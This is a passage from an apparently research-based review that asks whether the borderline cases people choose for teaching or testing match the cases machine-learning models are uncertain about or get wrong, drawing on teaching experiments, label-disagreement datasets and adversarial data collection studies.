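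A teacher who knows which feature the learner uses needs only two examples, but one who doesn't has to show all six inputs. Without (1, 2, 3), for example, a learner that uses the first feature could put its cut-off at 1.5 and get that input wrong. With k features, the teacher who doesn't know needs 2k examples, which is every input. So a person can know all the correct answers without knowing which inputs are borderline for the model.

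Testing the learner solves much of this problem. In Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm, the teacher checks the learner's predictions after each round, and the more often the learner misclassifies an input, the more likely the teacher is to use it as an example. The number of examples then stays within two logarithmic factors of the minimum, one in the number of inputs and one in the number of rules. In a second version, the learner can also answer "?" when the rules that fit its data disagree, so the teacher can see its uncertainty directly. The first algorithm checks the learner's answers on every input, which is practical for a program but not for a person.

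### Where people begin

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people start at the boundary. They asked 31 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photo cards of 31 everyday objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. A toothbrush and a building stayed fixed at the two ends, which left 29 cards for teaching. Participants then held up cards one at a time and told the robot whether each object was graspable. The researchers told them to use as few cards as they thought necessary.

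If the robot was learning a threshold along the ruler, two cards would have been enough, but participants used about eight on average. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. Nobody began in or around the region where their own labels changed. Fourteen participants started with opposite extremes and worked inwards, fourteen moved along the ruler in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues sorted people into these groups with a simple rule and adjusted two by hand. When asked why they had not started near the boundary, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

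The robot did not learn anything. Its gaze followed movement in the room, and participants did not know that it did not respond to the cards. The study shows where people start when they get no useful feedback, but it cannot show whether they target a model's uncertainty, because there was no model to compare their choices with.

Khan and colleagues defend starting with clear cases. People think of everyday objects as having many features, so the participants may have assumed that the robot saw them that way too. Suppose only one feature matters, and its true cut-off is 1/2. The learner attends to one feature at a time and picks a cut-off at random from those that fit its examples. The teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative example at b.

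On the relevant feature, every cut-off between b and a fits the examples, and a cut-off at θ misclassifies a share |θ − 1/2| of inputs. On the irrelevant features, the cut-offs that fit fill stretches with a total length of c, and each of them is wrong half the time. The learner's expected error, or risk, is the average over all of these cut-offs:

risk = ((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

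The risk is lowest when a and b are equally far from 1/2 and the gap between them is

a − b = √(c² + 2c) − c

The table applies these formulas to several values of c.

| c | Best gap | Risk at the best gap | Risk with both examples at the boundary | Risk with examples at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

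When c is above zero and both examples are right at the boundary, almost all the remaining cut-offs are on irrelevant features, and the learner does no better than guessing. A wider gap between the examples leaves more cut-offs on the relevant feature. Many of these are inaccurate, but they make the learner more likely to use the relevant feature, so clear cases help a learner that does not know which feature matters.

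c averages 1/3 for each irrelevant feature, so c = 10 corresponds to 31 features in total. As the teacher shows more examples, an irrelevant feature is less likely to happen to separate all the positives from all the negatives, and the best gap shrinks. With 31 features, the gap falls from 0.95 for the first pair to 0.83, 0.59 and 0.35 for the next three. People who started at the extremes and worked inwards followed a broadly similar path.

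This defence is weaker than it first appears. When c is 10, the best pair of examples reduces the risk only from 0.50 to 0.48, so where the first two cards come from hardly matters. The calculation also assumes that the teacher ignores the irrelevant features. If a teacher can find two objects that differ only in graspability, c is zero and the boundary is again the best place for examples. Khan and colleagues also developed the account to explain results they already had.

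Independent work gives some support for starting with clear cases. Zhu and colleagues report that perceptrons, simple classifiers that learn from one example at a time, have much better guarantees on learning speed when examples far from the boundary come first. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese listeners learned to distinguish English "r" from "l" better when training began with exaggerated sounds.

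### When people know what the learner is considering

Khan and colleagues' account predicts that people will start at the boundary if there are no irrelevant features. Suh and colleagues later came close to testing this in an experiment with 481 Mechanical Turk workers and a program that did learn. In the threshold task, workers taught a robot that they would pay up to $19,000 for a car, in a market where prices ranged from $10,000 to $30,000. Price was the only feature, and the researchers told workers that the robot was looking for a threshold. The ideal examples are an acceptable car at $19,000 and an unacceptable one at $19,001. An active learner needed 14 questions.

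Of the 38 people who chose all the examples themselves without advice, 20 opened with an ideal pair, and 12 of them stopped there. In the interval task, 15 of 37 opened with an ideal set of four, and again 12 stopped there. In Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, nobody started near the boundary. However, the instructions told workers that they could not afford a car over $19,000 "by even $1", which nearly gives away the second example. The figures also leave out everyone who gave a wrong label, 59 people across all versions of the experiment.

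Even with these hints, 15 of the 38 people in the threshold task and 22 of the 37 in the interval task stopped before their examples had determined the rule. Their comments suggest that some misunderstood the learner. Several added a typical price from the middle of the acceptable range because they thought the robot needed one. Some in the threshold task gave the lowest acceptable price as well as the highest, as if they were teaching a range.

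Suh and colleagues also let people choose the first few examples and then had the program ask about whatever was still unclear. This took an average of 6.6 labels in the threshold task and 13.1 in the interval task, about half as many as when the program asked all the questions. Even if the examples people choose are useless, they add at most two labels in the threshold task and four in the interval task to the number the program would need on its own. Showing people ideal examples for other price limits increased the share who taught perfectly.

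People also choose boundary cases for slightly more complex concepts. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) showed 18 students rectangles on a screen and asked them to mark two points that would help someone else infer each rectangle. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangles were in the corners, and 97% of the points outside were in the band nearest the edge. No learner was present either, but the students knew the learner would be looking for a rectangle.

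These points are informative partly because the learner knows that a teacher picked them. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rectangle, and the learner takes this into account. Two points in opposite corners then suggest the smallest rectangle that contains both. A standard classifier would not draw this conclusion, because it treats its training examples as a random sample.

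In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach a friend four patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings that did or did not match. People often wrote a matching string and then changed it slightly so that it no longer matched, for example from 12345 to 1234A. Their clusters of similar strings began with a match 102 times and with a non-match 28 times.

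This order combines the two strategies. People start with a clear positive example, then move to a near miss that is otherwise almost identical. In Khan and colleagues' formula, keeping everything else the same would make c small, and examples near the boundary work best when c is small.

Ouyang and Frank also built a learner that expected helpful examples. It usually did better than one that expected random examples, with accuracy of 0.8 versus 0.25 in one setting, but it had only three possible patterns to choose from for each rule.

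### What happens when people get teaching advice

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) gave people advice derived from teaching theory. They ran four online experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers taught programs with examples and could test the programs at any time.

In the first experiment, 160 people taught a robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. An angry face, for instance, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, and up to 14 other features did not matter. The robot kept track of every combination of features that fitted its examples. It classified a face only when all the combinations led to the same answer, and otherwise it replied "Not sure".

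The best way to teach this learner needs only four examples. The teacher first shows an angry face, then a second angry face as different from it as possible, with every irrelevant feature reversed, which proves that none of those features matters. The last two examples are near misses, faces that fail to be angry in just one way, by the brows or by the mouth.

Half of the participants received these steps as instructions, and the others were only asked to teach well with few examples. Only 17 of the 80 unguided teachers gave examples that fully identified the concept, compared with 41 of the 80 guided ones. After the minimum number of examples a perfect teacher would need, the learner's average accuracy was 0.39 with unguided teachers and 0.82 with guided ones. One unguided teacher and 17 guided teachers taught perfectly. Guided teachers who made mistakes mostly had trouble with the near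 misses, because they had to remember which features they had already changed.

Sixteen of the unguided teachers mentioned testing the robot. Some used a face as an example only if the robot replied "Not sure" to it, which amounts to uncertainty sampling by hand. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that testing helps teachers understand what the learner knows and choose more informative examples. They do not report how accurate these teachers' robots became, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Testing also took time, and the unguided sessions were longer.

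Testing was more useful with this learner than it would be with most models. The correct concept was always among the combinations it was tracking, so its definite answers were always right. It answered "Not sure" about every face it could not yet classify, and only examples of those faces could teach it anything. The low accuracy of the unguided group therefore means that many of their examples showed faces the robot could already classify, or faces whose labels ruled out few combinations. The classifier that mistook a white dog for a cat gives no "Not sure" signal, so a teacher would have to check its answers.

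The second experiment replaced the steps with general advice to make angry faces as varied as possible and other faces almost angry. The 40 people who received this advice did better than the unguided teachers but worse than those who had followed the steps. Several did not know how many examples to give. When eight features mattered, the advised group took slightly longer than the unguided teachers.

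In the third experiment, forty people taught a program to separate photographs of polar bears from those of other animals, choosing examples from 25 pictures of each kind. The program gave each new picture the label of the most similar example it had been given, with similarity based only on colours and their positions in the picture. Half of the participants were advised to choose pictures that were easy to confuse with the other kind. Their programs were more accurate than the others' after five examples, although both groups' programs ended up close to perfect on this small collection.

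The examples people chose are the most direct evidence in these experiments on whether human edge cases match a model's. Cakmak and Thomaz had told everyone that the robot analysed colour. People who were given the advice more often chose other animals in the snow and seals against blue water, which were borderline for the program. But they also favoured a picture of a panda, which looks like an edge case to a person because pandas and polar bears are both bears, but was not close to the boundary by colour. Knowing how the program worked improved people's choices, but they still used similarities that the program could not detect.

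In the last experiment, 40 people drew examples with a mouse to teach a program to tell the Greek letter alpha from other gestures. The researchers advised half of them to draw borderline alphas and near misses. Those participants' programs ended up more accurate on gestures that other people had drawn, and their sessions were shorter on average. When asked how they had taught, four of the 20 unguided participants described essentially the whole strategy, compared with two of 80 in the experiment with faces.

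All of these studies use toy concepts that fit in a sentence, and a person can often guess which features matter. Neither is true of most rules that people teach to large models. So far, language models have appeared in this research as teachers. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) had GPT-4 choose examples for simulated students, some of whom held a mistaken belief that gave the right answer on all but a few inputs. It recorded how often each teaching method picked one of those few inputs. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) used language models to repeat two experiments originally run with people, in which a teacher sees a learner's path through a network of rewards and chooses one connection to reveal. Neither study had people choose examples for a language model, which would show whether people's near misses are also near misses for the model.

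## Whether people and models find the same cases hard

Datasets in which several people label each item offer an indirect test of whether the cases people choose are ones a model is uncertain about. If people disagree most about the items on which a model is least certain, someone who picks contested cases will often pick ones the model is uncertain about. The people in these studies labelled items, judged their difficulty or predicted a model's answers, but none of them picked cases to give a model. The results therefore show how well human and model difficulty match on average, across sets of a hundred to several thousand items.

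### Images that people label differently

Singh and Pakrashi compared people with eight image classifiers from three model families on two collections of images. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 51 people labelled each one. FER+ has 3,572 test photographs of faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each. The researchers measured human disagreement as the entropy of the votes, and each model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities. The rank correlation between the two is 1 if people and the model put the images in the same order of difficulty, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the eight models, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight models raised it only to 0.36 and 0.57.

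The table shows how many images fell into each of their four disagreement profiles.

| Profile | People | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consensus | unanimous | unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Model-only disagreement | unanimous | divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Human-only disagreement | divided | unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Mutual disagreement | divided | divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

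On CIFAR-10H, the models disagreed on 21.6% of the images that divided people and on 7.2% of the others. On FER+, they disagreed on 53.5% and 18.6%. In both collections, the models were about three times as likely to disagree on an image that divided people, so choosing such images would find more model disagreement than choosing at random. However, all eight models agreed on nearly four in five of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people.

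When people disagreed about an image but the models agreed, the models were usually right. Most of the models were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 such images in CIFAR-10H and 103 of the 1,195 (9%) in FER+. Most were wrong on 497 of the 1,376 FER+ images (36%) that divided both people and models. Most images that divide only people would therefore be poor tests, because the models already label them correctly.

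A confidence threshold would not pick out the images people disagree on either. The models' average confidence was above 0.95 on 84% of CIFAR-10H images and 49% of FER+ images. Mean human disagreement on these high-confidence images was 0.057 for CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for FER+, not far below the full-dataset averages of 0.075 and 0.247.

### How rater numbers and training labels affect the result

The 50.4% figure is less striking than it looks, because 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight models. Suppose every person and every model independently departs from the usual answer on 2% of images. All 51 people would then agree on 36% of images, while all eight models would agree on 85%. In CIFAR-10H, the actual figures were 35.7% and 83.5%. Real disagreement clusters on difficult images, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests much of the gap between people and models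 could come from the number of voters.

The disagreements were also mostly small. One dissenter among 51 people gives a scaled entropy of 0.04, and two who choose the same wrong label give 0.07. Most of the divided CIFAR-10H images were well below the average of 0.075, so they had only one or two dissenters, probably too few for a moderation team to call a case contested.

The difference between the number of people and the number of models explains less of the result on FER+. The ten people were unanimous on 28% of images, as expected if each independently departed from the usual answer 12% of the time. At the same rate, the eight models would be unanimous on 36% of images, but they were unanimous on 56%. The 33.5% human-only disagreement on FER+, though smaller, is therefore better evidence of a real mismatch than the 50.4% on CIFAR-10H.

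Training labels are another reason for the models' confidence. Singh and Pakrashi trained the models only on the majority's label, so if seven people saw surprise in a face and three saw fear, the label was "surprise". A model that learns to give "surprise" a probability near 1 for such faces can be perfectly calibrated, because most people choose that label. Its confidence predicts the majority's answer but not the size of the majority. Singh and Pakrashi describe the models' confident agreement as the expected result of standard training.

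They also note that the correlations were higher on FER+, where the training labels came from majority votes, than on CIFAR-10H, where each training image had a single label from the original dataset. But the two datasets differ in subject and in the number of raters, so the comparison doesn't establish that the labels caused the higher correlations.

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) tested the effect of labels more directly. They used CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H, a set of 4,800 photographs with added visual noise, and estimated the models' uncertainty in six ways. The highest correlation between any of these estimates and human disagreement was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.005 on CIFAR-N and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H.

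Mendes and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that there is no clear correlation. The correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H are weak but statistically significant, and the CIFAR-10H result is close to what Singh and Pakrashi found on the same images. Only CIFAR-N shows no relationship. CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H both had four to six judgements per image, so the small number of raters can't be the whole explanation. The noise added to the ImageNet-16H images may have strengthened the correlation there by making some pictures much harder than others for both people and models.

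They then trained models on soft labels, which keep the split in the votes. The face above would have a target of 0.7 for "surprise" and 0.3 for "fear".

| Collection | Correlation with ordinary labels | Correlation with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Soft labels also improved calibration without reducing accuracy. So part of the mismatch comes from discarding the votes before training, but most of it remained when the researchers restored some of them.

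Mendes and colleagues also separately examined images that people labelled correctly and the model got wrong. The correlation for these images was between 0 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.01 and 0.10 on ImageNet-16H. People probably agreed on most of them, which leaves little variation to correlate. That is itself a problem for anyone choosing cases by hand, because the human votes give no sign that these images are difficult for the model.

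### Evidence from people working without a model

An experiment on decision aids had a more favourable result. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used a method that turns a classifier's scores into a list of plausible labels, with a long list indicating that the model is uncertain. They set the cut-off for including a label on held-out data so that the list contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 94%.

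Cresswell and colleagues tested people on three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. In each task, 50 people worked without seeing any lists. They were less accurate on items where the model's list was longer, and the researchers conclude that people and the model find the same examples difficult.

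This analysis was not preregistered, and it compares averages for groups of items, which can hide many exceptions. Among the photographs, the exceptions included bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones. The model did badly on these objects, and people who saw its lists for them tended to do worse than people who worked alone.

### Questions for language models

Moore and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 30 small language models whose calibration they tested. The researchers had human answers to 421 general-knowledge questions, 504 reading-comprehension questions and 8,724 survey questions. One survey question asked for something that might protect you from the sun at the beach. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy of the answers people chose. For the general-knowledge questions, they also had people's response times.

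The match between model uncertainty and human entropy was weak to moderate on general knowledge. It was consistent but very weak on the survey questions, and on reading comprehension it appeared only for some models and measures. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models resembled people less than their base versions did on nearly every measure, so results from a base model may overstate the match for the tuned version that people use.

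When the models wrote their own answers to the general-knowledge questions, the match almost disappeared. However, the only human measure for this version was response time, which had already matched the models less consistently on multiple-choice questions. The change of measure may account for some of the drop.

Moore and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict human disagreement from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. For Gemma 2 9B, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human disagreement, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities. The activations therefore contain some information about which questions divide people that the answer probabilities lack. Because the regression was trained on human data, its output predicts human disagreement and can't be taken as a measure of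 the model's own uncertainty.

The match can be closer when researchers know what makes a task difficult for people. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* tested people and models on logic problems whose content fitted or contradicted common beliefs about the world. Both failed more often when the content was abstract or contradicted those beliefs. The models' confidence was also related to human response times, even after the researchers controlled for correctness and for the fit with prior beliefs. Someone who writes a valid argument with an implausible conclusion therefore has a reasonable chance of lowering a model's confidence.

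A model can be less confident on the items people find hard and still answer them correctly. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, people made more errors on items with reciprocal actions, in which two people do the same thing to each other, and Llama-2-70B was less confident on these items. But it gave the correct answer a higher probability than incorrect answers on every item, and the newer o1-mini and GPT-5 also had perfect scores. A person who chose the reciprocal items would have found puzzles on which Llama-2-70B was less confident, but none that any of the three models got wrong.

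### Human doubt and model errors

Other studies recorded only whether models were wrong, so they don't directly measure uncertainty. The largest differences appear in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. The researchers used a second model to judge whether the reasoning cited a factor, such as an applicant's religion, as grounds for the decision. To check these judgements, two of the researchers labelled 100 examples and marked each label as clear or "maybe".

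| Model | Error rate on the 21 uncertain cases | Error rate on the 79 clear cases | Share of all its errors that were on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.6% | 5.1% | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 6.3% | 5 of 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.3% | 10.1% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.6% | 3.8% | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.8% | 5.1% | 4 of 9 |

With only 21 uncertain cases, GPT-5.2's underlying error rate on such cases could be from about 14% to 50%. It is much clearer that GPT-5.2 errs more often on uncertain cases than on the rest. If its nine errors had fallen at random among the 100 cases, six or more would have landed on the uncertain ones only about 0.2% of the time. The other four models also err more often on uncertain cases.

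It is harder to tell how many of these errors were mistakes by the models, because an error here means a departure from the two researchers' consensus, which is least reliable on the cases where they were unsure. If the consensus were wrong on a quarter of the uncertain cases, a model that judged every case correctly would still have a 25% error rate on them.

A model can also have a high error rate on uncertain cases and still make most of its errors on clear ones. GPT-5-mini made eight of its 15 errors on clear cases, because there were almost four times as many clear cases as uncertain ones. A tester who used only the uncertain cases would have missed more than half of its errors.

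In mathematics, the link between rated difficulty and errors is weaker. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language models on 2,000 questions with difficulty ratings based on a standard for mathematics competitions. The rank correlation between a question's rating and the share of models that got it wrong was 0.34. When the researchers grouped the questions by rating, the correlation between rating and average accuracy was −0.52.

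These figures are a poor substitute for a comparison with people. The standard is meant to measure how much reasoning a person needs, but a language model seems to have assigned the ratings. The questions also came from a collection of difficult problems, and leaving out easy questions tends to lower a correlation.

Li and colleagues found that rewording questions also made them harder for models, even when the reasoning steps stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the easiest third of difficulty levels, from 69% to 56% on the middle third and from 63% to 44% on the hardest. The new wording came from a model they had trained to make questions harder for other models. They assumed, but did not test, that people would find both versions equally hard. If they are right, someone who selects questions by mathematical depth will overlook many that models fail because of the wording.

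Rewriting questions affects some models much more than others. On a set of 30 competition questions, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 30% to 3% and GPT-5's fell from 93% to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 90%. Some of the rewrites also changed the mathematics.

### Where people expect a model to fail

A person can find a question easy and still expect a model to get it wrong, so people's predictions of model failure need to be tested separately from what they find hard. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people draw conclusions from one answer to another, and they collected 18,972 examples of it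 across 79 tasks.

People did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions. When they did, they often relied on connections that make sense for human abilities. People who saw a correct calculation in economics became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. The same model also worked out a player's position after a series of swaps in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording.

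To compare eight language models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would believe about new questions. They scored each belief as follows:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the estimated belief that the language model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 suits someone who would use the model on any question it has at least a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a weight of 99 suits someone who requires at least a 99% chance.

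GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in these models. But at 99% all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and each came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion.

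The low level of all the scores is more informative. Someone who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5 at any threshold, but at thresholds of 90% and above, no model's score was higher than 0.408. At those thresholds, the score depends mainly on the questions a model gets wrong. This implies that, on the whole, people expected the models to succeed on questions they failed. Someone looking for likely failures would tend to skip these questions.

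People in the survey saw only one answer from an unnamed model, while a red-teamer may spend days with a system and learn how it tends to behave. The results therefore apply more closely to policy writers or annotators who choose cases before trying them on the model.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared the performance of several families of language models with human judgements of difficulty. The models did better on tasks that people found easy. But no range of tasks was easy enough that users could rely on the larger and more heavily tuned models to be right. A test set of only hard cases would therefore miss some failures, even though models fail more often on harder tasks.

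José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the study, described a mismatch between the tasks on which people expect models to fail and those on which they do (Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*). His co-author Wout Schellaert argued that supervision by users will not solve this problem, because people also fail to recognise wrong answers (AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*).

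Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of unreliable answers, including this mismatch, from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call the examples anecdotal, and the collection gives no failure rate. All four models date from 2024, so the examples are also weak evidence of how often late-2026 systems fail on easy tasks.

### What a correlation means for twenty chosen cases

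Even a weak correlation between human disagreement and model uncertainty can make human choices much better than random ones. Suppose the two follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and someone picks the 1% of items that people disagree about most. The table shows how many of those items the model would be uncertain about.

| Rank correlation | Picks among the model's most uncertain 10% of items | Picks on which the model is more certain than on its median item |
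|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.24 | 26% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.55 | 61% | 4% |

The lowest correlation Singh and Pakrashi found was 0.24. At that level, contested cases would be more than twice as likely as random ones to be among those the model is most uncertain about, but a quarter of them would be cases it is more certain about than usual. At a correlation of 0.55, most contested cases would be useful for finding what the model is uncertain about.

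These percentages depend on the bell curve, and a correlation over a whole dataset can't show whether the relationship holds for the most extreme cases. If a team picks twenty images from a collection of 10,000, moving all twenty from the most uncertain end of the model's ranking to the most certain end would change the rank correlation by only about 0.012. A correlation of 0.35 could therefore occur whether the model is uncertain about all of the team's picks or certain about all of them. On CIFAR-10H, the images on which all eight models agreed covered the full range of human disagreement, so the models all agreed on some of the images that people disagreed about most.

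The table also assumes that the person knows which items people disagree about, but a policy writer usually has to guess. If those guesses correlate at 0.5 with actual disagreement, and disagreement correlates at 0.35 with the model's uncertainty, the correlation between the guesses and the model's uncertainty falls to about 0.18. This calculation assumes that the guesses are related to the model's uncertainty only through disagreement. Someone who has already seen the model fail may do better, because they can also base their guesses on those failures.

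People may be better at choosing kinds of cases than individual ones. Singh and Pakrashi found that the classes that divided people most also tended to divide the models most. These included contempt, disgust and fear on FER+ and cats and deer on CIFAR-10H. A team could use its judgement to choose a category and then use the model's probabilities to choose cases within it. Choosing categories by judgement can fail too, since the model in Cresswell and colleagues' tests had trouble with buckets and batteries, which people recognised more easily.

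For a team that already has its twenty cases, the correlation is only a rough prior. In a few minutes, the team can run the model on those cases and on a few hundred random ones and compare the entropies. If the team knows the correct labels, the same run will also show which confident answers are wrong.

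## What people find when they are asked to make a model fail

In adversarial data collection, people write or look for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, usually while they can see its answers. Researchers measure their success by the fooling rate, the share of submitted inputs that the model gets wrong and whose labels other people confirm as valid. An error made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%, so a high fooling rate can't show whether people found cases near the model's decision boundary or far from it. To find out, researchers also have to record the model's confidence, as Attenberg and colleagues did in Beat the Machine.

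### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues ran the project on two classifiers for web pages, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Their early designs show how much the task's rules affect what people find. In the second version, workers saw the classifier's answer immediately and earned a bonus for any error. The researchers wanted hateful pages that the classifier let through, but workers found it much easier to submit harmless pages that it flagged as hateful. Some workers submitted random pages and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.

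The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for each kind of error, so that the system could immediately reject pages of the wrong kind. In the final version, they scaled the bonus to the classifier's confidence. For comparison, they divided the classifier's range of scores, from 0 to 1, into bands of equal width, drew the same number of pages from each, and had student interns check them.

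| | Hate speech | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the pages workers submitted | 27% | over 25% |
| Errors in the sample | 9% | 16% |

In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors in the sample were near the decision boundary.

A sample drawn this way will contain mostly errors the classifier was uncertain about, almost regardless of its weaknesses. If a classifier is calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gets a quarter of the pages wrong, and its confidence is below 75% on three-quarters of those errors. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that checking only low-confidence pages would find the most errors, but these would all be known unknowns. The workers' real advantage was therefore the kind of error they found.

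The 27% is also a share of submissions, so it leaves out any pages that workers tried and discarded. Workers saw the classifier's answer before submitting and could drop a page that it got right and try another. Some of the other 73% of hate-speech submissions may have been pages that the classifier got right with low confidence, which earned a small bonus. Others may have been pages on which the worker and the judges disagreed about what counts as hate speech. The breakdown by confidence covers only the errors, so it can't show how confident the classifier was across all the pages people chose.

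The payment scheme matters even more for this question, because no group did the same task for a flat bonus. The result shows that untrained people can find confident errors when paid to, but not that they would look for them without that incentive. When any error earned a bonus, workers looked for the errors that were easiest to find.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors were isolated. They trained a new classifier on some of the pages workers found to tell missed pages from false alarms, and it did well on the rest. A classifier trained on the sample's errors did less well on its own held-out cases, and neither worked well on the other's errors. The researchers conclude that workers had found whole areas that the original model got wrong. The consistency could also be because workers searched in similar ways and found similar pages.

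### Showing people where the model is confident

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) approximated the model's confident predictions with short rules, such as "a review that contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad' is positive", and showed workers these rules. Each worker received a real review that fitted a rule and that the model confidently classified as positive. If the review was in fact negative, the worker had already found an unknown unknown. Otherwise, the worker had to edit the review until it was negative but still fitted the rule, for example by changing "the best film of the year" to "the best reason to stay at home".

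The tests used film reviews, food reviews and text messages, with a simple classifier based only on which words were present. Vandenhof and Law gave each confident error a value of 1 and subtracted a fixed amount for each action a worker took. Their method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues on the three collections. These percentages compare total value after these subtractions, so they don't show how many more errors the method found.

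In one variant, workers were asked to make the same edits without seeing the rule. They did much worse on the food reviews and text messages, which suggests that people have trouble guessing where a model is confident. Seeing the rule made little difference on the film reviews, where the rules were a poor guide to the model, with a precision of only 60.7%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues searched for the same kind of error without asking anyone to invent or find examples. Their algorithm takes a model's confident predictions of one class and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. A person then labels items the algorithm picks from each group. The algorithm samples more often from groups that have produced errors, but still samples from less explored ones. On the pictures of cats and dogs, it kept sampling brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and explored white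 chihuahuas until none were left. It explored white cats less, since they were in the training data. It did better than choosing pictures at random, by least similarity to the training data, or by lowest confidence.

However, the threshold for a "confident" prediction was only 0.65. With two possible answers, a prediction at that threshold has an entropy of 0.93 bits, so uncertainty sampling could also select some of the algorithm's unknown unknowns, unlike the fully confident errors in Beat the Machine.

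Both studies also made confident errors easier to find by creating them deliberately. Vandenhof and Law removed a cluster of similar examples from the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues removed groups of examples from three of their four collections, and in the fourth they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. Errors caused by a missing group tend to be similar, and a search by groups relies on that similarity. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, object that real errors may be scattered across many groups, so searching only the most promising groups would miss them. They also consider it unrealistic to ask workers to produce new photographs that fool a model.

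One method used captions that five people had written for each photograph, without any model in mind. If a photograph was similar to one set of images according to its captions and to a different set according to the model's internal features, the method flagged it as a likely confident error. In one such error, a classifier trained without any images of aeroplanes labelled one "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. People's ordinary descriptions can therefore help find a model's blind spots even when nobody is trying to fool it, but a program has to make the comparison.

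### What validation removes

Before researchers publish a collection of inputs written to fool a model, they usually have other people check the labels. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, explain why this is necessary and how it could go wrong. A writer succeeds by disagreeing with the model, and there are two ways for that to happen. If p is the share of people who would choose each label and q is the model's probabilities, the model's expected loss on a randomly chosen person's label is

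expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term is human disagreement, measured by entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's votes. If a model matched the votes perfectly, the second term would be zero, and the inputs with the highest loss would be the ones people disagreed about most.

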